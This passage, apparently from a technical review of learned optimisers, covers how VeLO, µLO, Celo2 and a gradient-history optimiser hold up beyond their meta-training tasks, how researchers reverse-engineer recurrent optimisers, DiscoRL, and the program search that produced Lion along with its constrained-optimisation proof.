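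On validation data, VeLO did better than its rivals, reaching three of the four targets while Adam reached one. Its validation accuracy on the image task was 72.9%, against 69.9% for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these models were overfitting, so an optimiser that reduced the training loss less could score higher on new data. If they are right, VeLO's validation results were partly due to its poor performance on training loss, which its meta-objective had rewarded it for reducing.

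The two papers disagree most directly about tuning. Metz and colleagues say that VeLO needs none, while Rezk and colleagues treat the number of training steps VeLO is given as a critical hyperparameter. When they gave it the full number, it reached the training target for the graph network but missed the one for advertising. When they gave it 75% of that number, the reverse happened. Adam with a decaying learning rate also requires the run length to be set, so VeLO still has fewer settings. However, its remaining setting can determine whether a run succeeds.

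They also disagree about training loss. After a fixed number of steps, default Adam had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four tasks. The exception was the graph network, the only MLCommons task on which Metz and colleagues had found that VeLO did worse. Four tasks are too few to rank optimisers in general, and the set-ups differ enough that neither result refutes the other. Rezk and colleagues think the main reasons for the discrepancy are that the original MLCommons comparison included only Adam and that VeLOdrome resembles the meta-training tasks. Metz and colleagues also describe VeLOdrome as similar to those tasks, and the MLCommons models as significantly larger than any used in meta-training. The results show that VeLO has a large advantage on tasks similar to its meta-training tasks and a mixed record on tasks less like them.

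### Scaling updates to the width of a network

One of VeLO's weaknesses, its trouble with large models, has a partial theoretical explanation. A unit in a hidden layer with $n$ inputs computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}x_j .$$

Widening the network increases $n$. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. If the weights have variance $1/n$, $z_i$ is about the same size at any width.

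Updates don't cancel in this way. On a single training example, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. If an update rule $u$ subtracts $u(\delta_i x_j)$ from each weight, then $z_i$ changes by

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(\delta_i x_j)\,x_j .$$

Each term contains $x_j$ twice, once inside the update and once outside. If $u$ keeps the sign of the gradient, all the terms have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to $n$. If every input is 1 or −1 and the rule changes each weight by 0.001, one step moves $z_i$ by about 0.13 in a layer of width 128 and by about 8.2 in a layer of width 8,192. Dividing the update by $n$ makes the change the same at every width.

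This is the main idea of the maximal update parametrisation, a set of scaling rules for the initial weights, the output layer and the updates. Yang and Hu proposed it in 2021 as the only stable scheme of its kind in which every layer learns features from the data. Researchers then found that it also let them tune Adam's learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Train Small, Generalize Large*, derived the corresponding rules for VeLO and for the small network with 39 inputs per parameter, and published the final version as *µLO* (2026). For a weight $w$ in a hidden layer, the update becomes

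$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac1n\,\alpha\,\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

where the neural optimiser outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.001. VeLO also outputs $\alpha$, a learning rate for the whole matrix, which is 1 for the smaller network.

The argument works for a black-box rule because it uses only the sizes of the inputs and outputs, not how $d$ depends on the gradient. The size of $\delta_i$ depends on width, but these optimisers rescale their input features to a standard size across each weight matrix. A fixed network that receives inputs of the same size at every width also produces outputs of the same size. The proof does assume that the weights and the data become aligned during training, as in the sum above. In the 2024 version, Thérien and colleagues analyse the first step of training for a simplified optimiser that receives only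 the gradient, and say that the analysis extends to similar inputs such as running averages.

The result concerns the size of the changes, not whether they help. If we reversed the sign of every update, the scaling would still be correct, but the loss would rise.

Thérien and colleagues meta-trained their optimisers on three-layer image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps. Meta-training the small optimiser took 100 GPU-hours. They also meta-trained the same architectures on the same tasks with the same compute but without the scaling rules.

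- **Width.** On wider versions of the meta-training task, the small optimiser without the rules diverged at widths above 2,048. With the rules, the training loss kept improving up to width 8,192. Both scaled optimisers also trained language models and vision transformers up to width 3,072.
- **Depth.** With 16 layers, the scaled optimisers remained stable. Of those without the rules, the small one diverged at once on the image classifier, and the VeLO architecture diverged on both kinds of transformer.
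- **Run length.** The scaled optimisers kept lowering the loss for 25,000 steps, 25 times the length used in meta-training. The best unscaled ones made no progress on one model, became unstable on another, and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third.

The theory covers only width. Thérien and colleagues suspect that stable activations also account for the improvements in depth and run length, but have no proof. Even for width, the scaling rules alone were not enough. An optimiser meta-trained only at width 128 did worse on wide networks than the one meta-trained at all three widths. The theory describes how sizes behave as width grows, so narrow and wide networks may still differ in other ways.

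Across the widest versions of five tasks, the small scaled optimiser had an average rank of 1.6 out of six after 5,000 steps, and the scaled VeLO architecture had 2.0. Adam with the same scaling rules came next at 2.6, followed by ordinary AdamW at 3.8. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings of each hand-designed optimiser per task, but only at width 1,024. AdamW might have done better if they had retuned it at the larger widths, but they lacked the compute.

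### Normalised updates

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, take the size of the update away from the neural optimiser altogether. A network with two hidden layers of eight units proposes an update $\Delta$ for each weight matrix. Celo2 then orthogonalises it, which gives all directions in the matrix roughly equal strength, and divides it by its root mean square:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|_{\mathrm{rms}}} - \eta_t\,\omega\,p_t .$$

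Here $p_t$ is the weight matrix, $\omega$ sets the weight decay, and $\eta_t$ is a learning rate that the user chooses. The update would be the same even if the network's output on a new task were a thousand times too large.

With only one parameter, the normalised update is always 1 or −1, so each step moves the parameter by exactly $\eta_t$, apart from weight decay. With a fixed $\eta_t$ of 0.1, even a network that always picks the right direction will usually end up jumping back and forth across the minimum. Reducing $\eta_t$ to zero over the run, as Moudgil and colleagues' learning-rate schedule for language models does, avoids this. Normalisation can't correct a wrong direction, so a network that outputs the wrong sign on an unfamiliar task moves uphill at the same speed.

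Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of tiny images, 8 pixels by 8, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the meta-training models. This run lasted about 12,000 steps, judging by the amount of text and the batch size, and Celo2 reached a lower loss than both tuned AdamW and VeLO. In the longest test, a vision transformer trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. On three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO's scores stagnated much lower.

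Users of Celo2 have to find the learning rate themselves. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values, along with several weight decays. The best learning rate was about 0.0005 for a language model with 30 million parameters but 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion, so a value tuned on the small model would have been over 20 times too high for the larger one. Celo2 also leaves some parameters, such as embeddings, to Adam. It needs about five times the memory of the model's parameters, compared with three times for Adam, and took about 1.3 times as long to run.

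Muon orthogonalises a running average of gradients, and one variant of Celo2 differs from it only in orthogonalising the learned network's output instead. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final loss was 3.3559 for this variant, 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3679 for standard Celo2. Most of Celo2's performance on that task could therefore come from the hand-designed steps around the network. Moudgil and colleagues did not compare Celo2 with Muon at 1.3 billion parameters, where Huang and colleagues later found Muon ahead of their own neural optimisers.

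### Recombining past gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restricted the direction of the update as well. Their optimiser stores averages of past gradients over separate time spans, the most recent covering one step and each older one up to twice as many as the one before. For every group of up to 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights chooses how much each average counts:

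$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \qquad 0 < \sum_h a_h < 2 .$$

Here $S_h$ is a stored average and $a_h$ its coefficient. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of observed gradients, and its length is less than twice that of the longest stored average. This doesn't guarantee convergence. If the optimiser gives the newest gradient a coefficient of 1 and all the others 0, it is gradient descent with a step size of 1, which diverges on any quadratic with curvature above 2.

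Choi and colleagues meta-trained an optimiser on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. Runs lasted 160 steps, they differentiated through only 20 steps at a time, and the whole procedure took 0.87 GPU-hours. They then used the optimiser to train BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words, for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long as a meta-training run. The validation loss was 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. On a similar model that predicts the next word, the difference after 50,000 steps was much smaller, 4.25 against 4.27.

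In both tests, Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer. When the learned optimiser updated every parameter, its loss was higher than Adam's on both models (3.89 against 3.82, and 4.30 against 4.27). Its advantage on BERT-Tiny also disappeared when the stored gradients covered only the last 63 steps, as they had in meta-training.

The learned optimiser did better in other areas, with the highest accuracy in seven of nine tests with graph networks. On a vision transformer, its final accuracy was 31.7%, against 28.0% for Adam and 31.2% for gradient descent with momentum. But Choi and colleagues ran all the hand-designed optimisers at fixed default settings, without reducing the learning rate during the run. Their results show that the learned optimiser stays stable for 100,000 steps and can beat an untuned baseline, but not whether short unrolls make it perform worse than a hand-designed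 optimiser with a well-tuned schedule.

### Comparing the evidence

The table summarises the five evaluations. The size of the largest model in the last row is an estimate based on Adam's memory use.

| Optimiser | Meta-training tasks | Largest test | Longest run (steps) | Main baselines | Failures or weak results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, original tests | Wide range of mostly small models, up to 200,000 steps | 8 billion parameters | 200,000 or more | Tuned Adam and NAdamW | Large models, long runs, continued training, reinforcement learning |
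| VeLO, re-evaluation | As above | Four MLCommons tasks | About 157,000 | Five optimisers at default settings | Missed three of four training targets |
| µLO | Three-layer image classifiers, 1,000 steps | Image classifier of width 8,192, transformers of width 3,072 | 25,000 | AdamW and scaled Adam, tuned at width 1,024 | Slightly behind the best baseline on some transformers |
| Celo2 | Classifiers of 8×8 images, up to 2,000 steps | 1.3 billion parameters | 50,000 | Tuned AdamW, VeLO, Muon on one model | Learning rate needs tuning for each task |
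| Gradient-history optimiser | Four networks under 10,000 parameters, 160 steps | About 7 million parameters | 100,000 | Adam and gradient descent at default settings | Worse than Adam when it updates a whole language model |

VeLO had by far the broadest meta-training, yet Celo2 did better on large models after a few hours of meta-training on tiny images. The design of the rule can evidently make up for a narrow set of tasks. The clearest evidence comes from µLO, because Thérien and colleagues compared optimisers that differed only in their scaling rules. Moudgil and colleagues also tested their constraint separately, on the language model with 30 million parameters and without orthogonalisation. Normalising the updates reduced the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81, but only if meta-training used normalisation too; adding it afterwards gave a loss of 3.99.

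Besides the constraints, varying the meta-training tasks contributed, and it mattered more than normalisation. In the same series of tests, the loss rose to 4.42 when Moudgil and colleagues stopped randomly rescaling the parameters of the meta-training models. They chose design details such as the number of hidden units by their effect on this language model. The results on larger language models are therefore not a fully independent test, even though meta-training included no language modelling.

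The designers can derive in advance only the size of µLO's changes as width grows, the length of Celo2's steps, and the fact that the third optimiser only combines past gradients. These properties rule out some failures, such as a sudden enormous step in Celo2, but none of them implies that the loss will fall on a new task. The researchers had to run the optimisers to learn that it did.

There is also no agreed measure of how much a new task differs from the training tasks. Run length alone is a poor guide, since the gradient-history optimiser remained stable at 625 times its meta-training length, while VeLO deteriorated at a length included in its meta-training. On the materials task, VeLO would have looked excellent in a test of 150,000 steps but poor in one of 200,000.

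## What researchers have found inside trained optimisers

Test runs show whether a neural optimiser lowers the loss, but not how. To find out, researchers can feed it chosen gradients, track its stored state and compare its behaviour with well-understood rules.

### Two ways to read a recurrent optimiser

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, meta-trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks. Each optimiser is a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, that handles every parameter separately and receives only that parameter's gradient:

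$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, g_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + w^\top h_{t+1} .$$

Here $F$ is the GRU, $h$ is its state and $w$ is a list of learned output weights.

The first task was a set of random linear regressions, and the second was the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley. In the third, the optimiser trained an 8,577-parameter network to separate two crescents of points, and in the fourth, it trained an 82,250-parameter convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits. Runs lasted 200 steps, and the meta-objective was the average training loss. On its own task, each learned optimiser had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though Maheswaranathan and colleagues had tried 2,500 settings for each of those three. On linear regression, momentum did better late in the run, but the learned optimiser had the lower average because it started faster.

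The first tool is a plot of the optimiser's step against the gradient while the optimiser's internal state is held fixed. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Clipping, which limits the effect of large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp, which divides by a running average of gradient sizes, changes its slope. The slope at a gradient of zero therefore serves as an effective learning rate for any optimiser.

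The second tool is a numerical search for fixed points, which are states $h$ that don't change as long as the gradient $g$ stays the same. The search minimises the distance between $F(h,g)$ and $h$. Close to a fixed point, a linear map approximates the GRU, and linear maps are easy to analyse.

One recurrent unit is enough to try out both tools:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5\,h_t + g_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,h_{t+1} .$$

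When the gradient is zero, the state shrinks to 0 and stays there. Near 0, $\tanh(z)$ is close to $z$, so the rule becomes $h_{t+1} \approx 0.5\,h_t + g_t$, which is momentum with $\beta = 0.5$ and step size 0.1. Near the minimum of a quadratic, it converges if the curvature is below 30, by the condition $0 < sa < 2+2\beta$.

### Momentum as slow modes

A GRU with $N$ units has an $N \times N$ Jacobian matrix at a fixed point. Along each eigenvector of this matrix, the linearised state follows

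$$v_{j,t+1} = \beta_j v_{j,t} + \alpha_j g_t + \text{constant},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the eigenvalue. Each of these modes is momentum with its own timescale and learning rate. If $\beta_j = 0.95$, the influence of a gradient halves in about 14 steps, whereas with $\beta_j = 0.3$ it is nearly gone after three or four. The slow modes, with eigenvalues close to 1, therefore provide the optimiser's longer memory.

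On the first three tasks, the optimiser's state always converged to a single fixed point, and one or two modes dominated the behaviour around it. Moving the state along the slow direction shifted the update curve vertically, as in ordinary momentum.

The best evidence comes from a linear regression optimiser that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed at an earlier stage of meta-training, when it only matched momentum. It had one dominant mode, whose eigenvalue and learning rate agreed with the best momentum settings for that task. Running this mode alone reproduced the full optimiser's behaviour almost exactly. With more meta-training, the optimiser outperformed momentum.

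Such a description makes it possible to calculate where an optimiser is stable. Suppose that several modes contribute to the step with positive step sizes $s_j$ and that every $\beta_j$ lies between 0 and 1. A short calculation shows that the linearised optimiser converges on a quadratic of curvature $a$ exactly when

$$a\sum_j \frac{s_j}{1+\beta_j} < 2 .$$

With one mode, this is the usual condition for momentum. For two modes with step sizes 0.1 and 0.2 and eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, the limit on the curvature is about 10.8. The result applies only near the fixed point, where the linear approximation holds.

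The digit optimiser was more complicated. Its states settled at different points along a curve of fixed points, and moving along the curve changed the effective learning rate. Several modes contributed to momentum.

### Clipping, adaptation and schedules

In the one-unit example, the step from a state of 0 is $-0.1\tanh(g)$, so it never exceeds 0.1 in size, however large the gradient. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar flattening in the optimisers for the first three tasks. Nearly all gradients on linear regression fell in the straight part of the curve, while a small but significant share on the Rosenbrock function reached the flat part. They suggest that this clipping lets the optimiser take large steps in the function's valley without diverging when a step lands on the steep sides.

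Some clipping is unavoidable in this design because the units of a GRU stay between −1 and 1 if they start there, so the step cannot exceed the sum of the absolute output weights. Meta-training determines only where the curve flattens.

The digit optimiser's curve bends back at large gradients instead of levelling off. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same bend when they repeated meta-training with other random seeds, but they could not explain what benefit, if any, it has. The four-unit network discussed earlier also has a curve that bends back, and it diverges when started too far from the minimum. The digit optimiser will not necessarily fail in the same way, but its response to unusually large gradients is worth testing.

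Several large gradients in a row lower the optimiser's effective learning rate by shifting its state. In the one-unit example, a constant gradient of 2 draws the state towards 0.986, and the slope of the update curve at zero falls from 0.1 to 0.079. For the first three tasks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the fixed points for many gradient values. These points formed an S-shaped curve, and the effective learning rate fell towards both ends.

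RMSProp has a similar effect, but it works by explicitly averaging squared gradients. The learned mechanism is new and may explain part of the performance gain. The lowest learning rates along the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that momentum needs a rate low enough to handle the occasional large gradient, while the learned optimiser can raise its rate when gradients are small.

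Researchers looked for learning-rate schedules by feeding the optimisers gradients of zero. In the optimisers for linear regression and digits, the state still moved from its starting point to a fixed point, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell as it moved. The movement was perpendicular to the output weights, so it did not change the parameters. The other two optimisers had no clear schedule.

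The digit optimiser also used different learning rates for different parts of the network, although its only input is a gradient. It gave biases lower rates than weights, and later layers higher rates than earlier ones. Bias gradients were much larger than weight gradients in the later layers, so the optimiser may have used gradient size to tell them apart. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Multiplying the gradients of some biases by a constant would test this explanation directly.

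### Effects on the trained network

In *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2024) studied the updates that learned optimisers make rather than the optimisers' internal state. They meta-trained LSTM optimisers like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues on digit classifiers with 20 hidden units, in runs of up to 200 steps.

Their main result concerns symmetries. If a ReLU unit has one incoming weight $w_1$ and one outgoing weight $w_2$, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ must therefore satisfy $w_1 g_1 = w_2 g_2$. The steps of plain gradient descent obey this constraint, but those of most other rules do not. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, the gradients might be 1 and 2. A rule that uses only their signs changes both weights by the same amount, which breaks the constraint.

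The learned optimisers mostly broke such constraints more than gradient descent or Adam did, particularly in the first steps, when the loss fell fastest. Lion, a sign-based rule found by searching over programs, broke them more gradually but eventually by more. When Sobotka and colleagues penalised symmetry breaking during meta-training, the resulting optimisers were much slower.

They conclude that the freedom to break symmetries is important. However, their penalty measures the absolute size of the deviation, which doubles when the update doubles, so it discourages large steps as well as symmetry breaking. The learned optimisers began with larger updates than any of the hand-designed rules, so smaller steps could explain some of the slowdown.

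The updates also contained fewer extreme outliers than the gradients, as expected if the optimisers clip. Even so, the updates varied more between batches of data than those of gradient descent, Adam or Lion. On two of the three types of network, the loss began to rise after about 500 steps. The updates became more prone to outliers at the same time, but it is unclear which change caused the other.

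### Turning a network into a formula

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, tried to replace a neural optimiser with a short formula. They ran the optimiser, recorded its inputs and steps, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduces the steps from the inputs. This method mutates a population of formulas and keeps those that fit well without being too complicated. They used 5,000 recorded samples, and the formulas could include the 20 most recent gradients.

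One formula for an LSTM optimiser was

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\Big(\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\Big).$$

The first factor is a step size that shrinks over time. The sum over past gradients resembles momentum. The last bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so it limits the step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found these three mechanisms, among others, by studying the state. The formula also implies that no step can exceed 0.013, but this limit holds for the LSTM only to the extent that the formula matches it.

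Zheng and colleagues measured how well the formula matched the network's steps by $R^2$, the share of the variation in those steps that the formula accounts for. For LSTM optimisers that received raw gradients, $R^2$ was low, at 0.46 on one problem and 0.54 on another. For optimisers that received Adam-style averages, it was 0.93 or 0.94. The method was not always reliable on known rules either. In one test it recovered gradient descent perfectly and Adam with an $R^2$ of 0.89, but in another, with different settings, the $R^2$ for Adam was only 0.25 to 0.31.

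Zheng and colleagues tested how much performance their formulas retained by deriving them on one small digit classifier and using them to train a deeper one. The table gives average loss, so lower is better.

| Neural optimiser | Original network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, improved meta-training | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Adam-style inputs | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Adam-style inputs, improved meta-training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
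| Adam-style inputs, smaller network | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Adam-style inputs plus a third type, smaller network | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With Adam-style inputs, the formulas lose little performance, and the differences are well within the reported spread of results. But these inputs already contain running averages and a rescaled gradient, so part of the calculation is done before the formula is applied, and the formula itself is just a weighted sum of clipped inputs. Zheng and colleagues got a formula of this form from the best optimiser whichever of three problems they used for meta-training, but they got three quite different formulas from the raw-gradient LSTM.

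They also adjusted the best formula's coefficients while training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, to sort pictures into ten classes. This raised accuracy from between 91.3% and 94.4% to between 95.3% and 95.5%, about the same as the 95.31% reached by the best hand-tuned version of gradient descent. The raw-gradient formulas did much worse, and one ended at 10.0%, no better than guessing.

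Lengthening the formula, from a complexity score of 100 to 200, cut accuracy on ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 12.0%. Zheng and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, meaning that the formula had adapted to peculiarities of the recorded samples.

### DiscoRL and its learned predictions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. People usually design the algorithm that determines what the agent learns from those rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for one instead. They ran the search only on toy environments, but the resulting algorithm also made some progress on Atari video games. The search had also produced a form of bootstrapping, which uses later predictions to improve current ones. In 2022, however, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* noted that searches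 with so little built-in structure had not yet beaten hand-designed algorithms.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their *Nature* paper, describes a much larger search. DiscoRL searches over the weights of a "meta-network" that sets the loss for each agent. An ordinary optimiser then changes the agent's parameters to reduce that loss, so the learned rule determines what the agent should learn, not the size of each parameter change. DiscoRL trains many agents in parallel, each in its own environment, and uses gradients of their performance to improve the shared meta-network.

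The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections outside the search, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more environments, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments whose observations and actions were very different from those in the search. It also worked for agents with more parameters and training data, and performance improved as the search covered more varied environments.

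This breadth is notable because reinforcement-learning algorithms often transfer poorly, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out. Achieving it required an unusually large search. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller study based on the same procedure, reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. The search for Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of experience across the Atari games.

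DiscoRL's agents also make predictions, and the search determines what they should predict without anyone specifying it in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices of action will be. This shows what information is available to the rule, but establishing how the rule uses it requires further experiments.

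In one such experiment, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares the Disco rule with and without its auxiliary component on Catch, a simple game played on a grid. On an 8×8 grid, the final scores were practically identical. When the reward's location changed during training on that grid, the average score after the change was 0.125 higher without the component. On a 16×16 grid, the version without the component scored 0.76 lower on a normalised scale. A study of the small grid alone would have suggested that the component was useless or slightly harmful.

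*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also tests Disco103 outside its original setting, on flocking and navigation tasks with several agents. Rewards were higher with longer training on both tasks, but the comparison had only two samples per condition.

### How far a dissection reaches

The results of all these methods depend on which inputs and states researchers examine. On its training tasks, the four-unit network's update curve would be a straight line that symbolic regression could fit perfectly, even though the network can diverge from other starting points. Extending the plot to larger gradients would reveal the problem. The same check is impractical for an optimiser with 39 inputs per parameter, because testing every combination of just ten values per input would take $10^{39}$ evaluations.

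The findings also depend on which optimiser is analysed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues mostly analysed the best optimiser for each task, and of those four, only two had the schedule and only one had the curve of fixed points. They also say that they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together. Finding momentum in one GRU therefore justifies looking for it in another neural optimiser, but not assuming that it is there.

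The findings suggest specific experiments. If the optimiser's state encodes a learning-rate schedule, resetting the state halfway through a run should make the learning rate rise and fall again. If slow modes provide the momentum, removing them should make the optimiser respond mainly to the latest gradient. A failed prediction would show that the description is wrong or incomplete.

The curvature limit above is exact for the extracted modes, but a successful prediction doesn't prove that it holds for the full optimiser. A proof would have to bound the difference between the extracted modes and the full optimiser for every state and gradient that a run could reach. The close match that Maheswaranathan and colleagues observed for their momentum-like optimiser makes such a bound plausible on linear regression, but doesn't establish one.

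## Update rules found as programs, and proofs obtained afterwards

A search over programs returns the update rule itself, whereas a formula distilled from a neural optimiser only approximates what the network computes. Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about a particular program, and several exist for Lion, an update rule that researchers at Google found by program search in 2023.

### The search behind Lion

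An earlier project, AutoML-Zero (2020), tried to search every component of a machine-learning system at once and evaluated its programs on toy tasks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues narrowed the search to the optimiser and aimed for one that would work on full-size networks.

Each candidate is a short program that runs once per training step. It receives the parameters, the gradient, the scheduled learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for the stored variables. Every line applies one of 45 mathematical functions to variables or constants. AdamW takes nine lines in this language. With eight variables and two arguments per function, there are about $10^{31}$ programs of that length, even ignoring the choice of constants.

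Very few of these programs work well. The best of more than two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search that started from AdamW, with a population of 1,000 programs. In each round, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one and changed the copy by inserting a line, deleting a line or altering one argument. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. The search kept lines that had no effect, since a later mutation might make them useful, and by the end they made up about 70% of a typical program.

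Before training anything, the system traced how each program's outputs depended on its inputs. This exposed programs that had errors or computed the same thing as an earlier one. About 89% of candidates were duplicates, so they needed no training run. The rest trained small models for up to 20 minutes on one chip and were scored on validation accuracy or perplexity. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. VeLO's meta-training took roughly 40 times as many, although the chips may not be comparable.

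The search raised the score on these small tasks, which was its meta-objective, but this did not always produce better optimisers. In many runs, the score kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger got worse, which Chen, Liang and colleagues call meta-overfitting. It set in after about 15% of one search and after about 90% of another. Half of 50 runs showed it early, and the runs in which it came late produced programs that did better on the larger task.

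They responded with a second round of selection. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than the original before they tried it on one 100 times larger. Even these larger tasks needed far less computation than the networks they ultimately wanted to train, which could require more than 10,000 times as much as the tasks in the search.

### From the discovered program to Lion

With the ineffective lines removed, the program that became Lion still had a dozen lines. Its core, for gradient $g$, parameter $x$ and stored average $v$, was

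$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} + 0.46\,x .$$

The fraction simplifies to the sign of $m$. Substituting the first formula into the second gives $v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$, which is an ordinary running average. The remaining lines clipped the gradient, took its arcsine and computed a hyperbolic cosine. The program overwrote the hyperbolic cosine before using it, so removing it changed nothing. Removing the clipping and the arcsine did change the result, but Chen, Liang and colleagues saw no drop in quality, so they deleted those too.

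The result is Lion:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \omega x_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\omega$ is the weight decay, and the defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Lion stores one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step.

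The clean-up changed the rule as well as its notation. A running average with factor 0.997 covers roughly the last 330 gradients, compared with roughly the last 100 for a factor of 0.99. Proofs about Lion therefore do not automatically apply to the program that the search returned.

### Weight decay as a limit on parameter size

Lion had no theoretical explanation when it appeared. Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that it combined elements of several existing optimisers but fitted no theoretically grounded category. They explain its behaviour through weight decay. The sign term has magnitude at most 1. When a parameter's magnitude exceeds $1/\omega$, the decay term $\omega x$ outweighs the sign term and the parameter shrinks, whatever the gradient. Lion therefore minimises the loss subject to every parameter lying between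 $-1/\omega$ and $1/\omega$.

Rearranging the update makes this easy to see:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\omega)\,x_t + \eta\omega\left(-\frac{\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}{\omega}\right).$$

Each step moves a parameter a fraction $\eta\omega$ of the way towards one end of its permitted interval. A parameter inside the interval therefore can't leave it, and if a parameter is outside, its distance from the interval shrinks by at least that fraction per step. For one vision transformer, Chen, Liang and colleagues used $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\omega = 10$. The limit is then 0.1, and at that learning rate the distance of any parameter outside the interval at least halves about every 700 steps. In 2025, Sfyraki and Wang noted that the formula also has the form of a step in Frank–Wolfe, an old method for constrained optimisation in which each step moves towards the most promising corner of the permitted region.

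A one-parameter loss shows how unusual this form of decay is. Let $f(x) = (x-3)^2/2$ and set the decay coefficient $\omega$ to 1. Gradient descent with the same decay term stops where $(x-3) + x = 0$, at 1.5. Lion stops at 1, the end of the interval $[-1, 1]$, because the sign term and the decay cancel there. If the minimum is at 0.5 instead, gradient descent stops at 0.25, but Lion hovers around 0.5. Weight decay doesn't change where Lion settles as long as the minimum of the loss lies inside the interval.

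This limit on parameter size would hold for any rule whose output stays between −1 and 1, including a neural optimiser with a tanh output, but it does not imply that the loss falls. To prove convergence, Chen, Liu and colleagues found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that an algorithm can only decrease. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives the function for a family of rules that includes Lion and Muon.

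The argument is short for one parameter if we treat training as a continuous process and leave out the extra weight on the current gradient. The rule is then $\dot m = g - m$ and $\dot x = -\mathrm{sign}(m) - \omega x$, where dots stand for rates of change. Consider

$$V = f(x) + |m| + \omega m x .$$

Differentiating and substituting the two rules gives

$$\dot V = -(1+\omega)\big(|m| + \omega m x\big).$$

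Inside the permitted interval, $\omega x$ is at most 1 in absolute value, so the last bracket can't be negative and $V$ never increases. The loss can still rise for a while, as when momentum carries $x$ past the minimum, but the other terms of $V$ then fall by at least as much. At a resting point, $m$ equals the gradient, and either the gradient is zero or $x$ is at an end of its interval with the negative gradient pointing outward.

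### Convergence rates and their conditions

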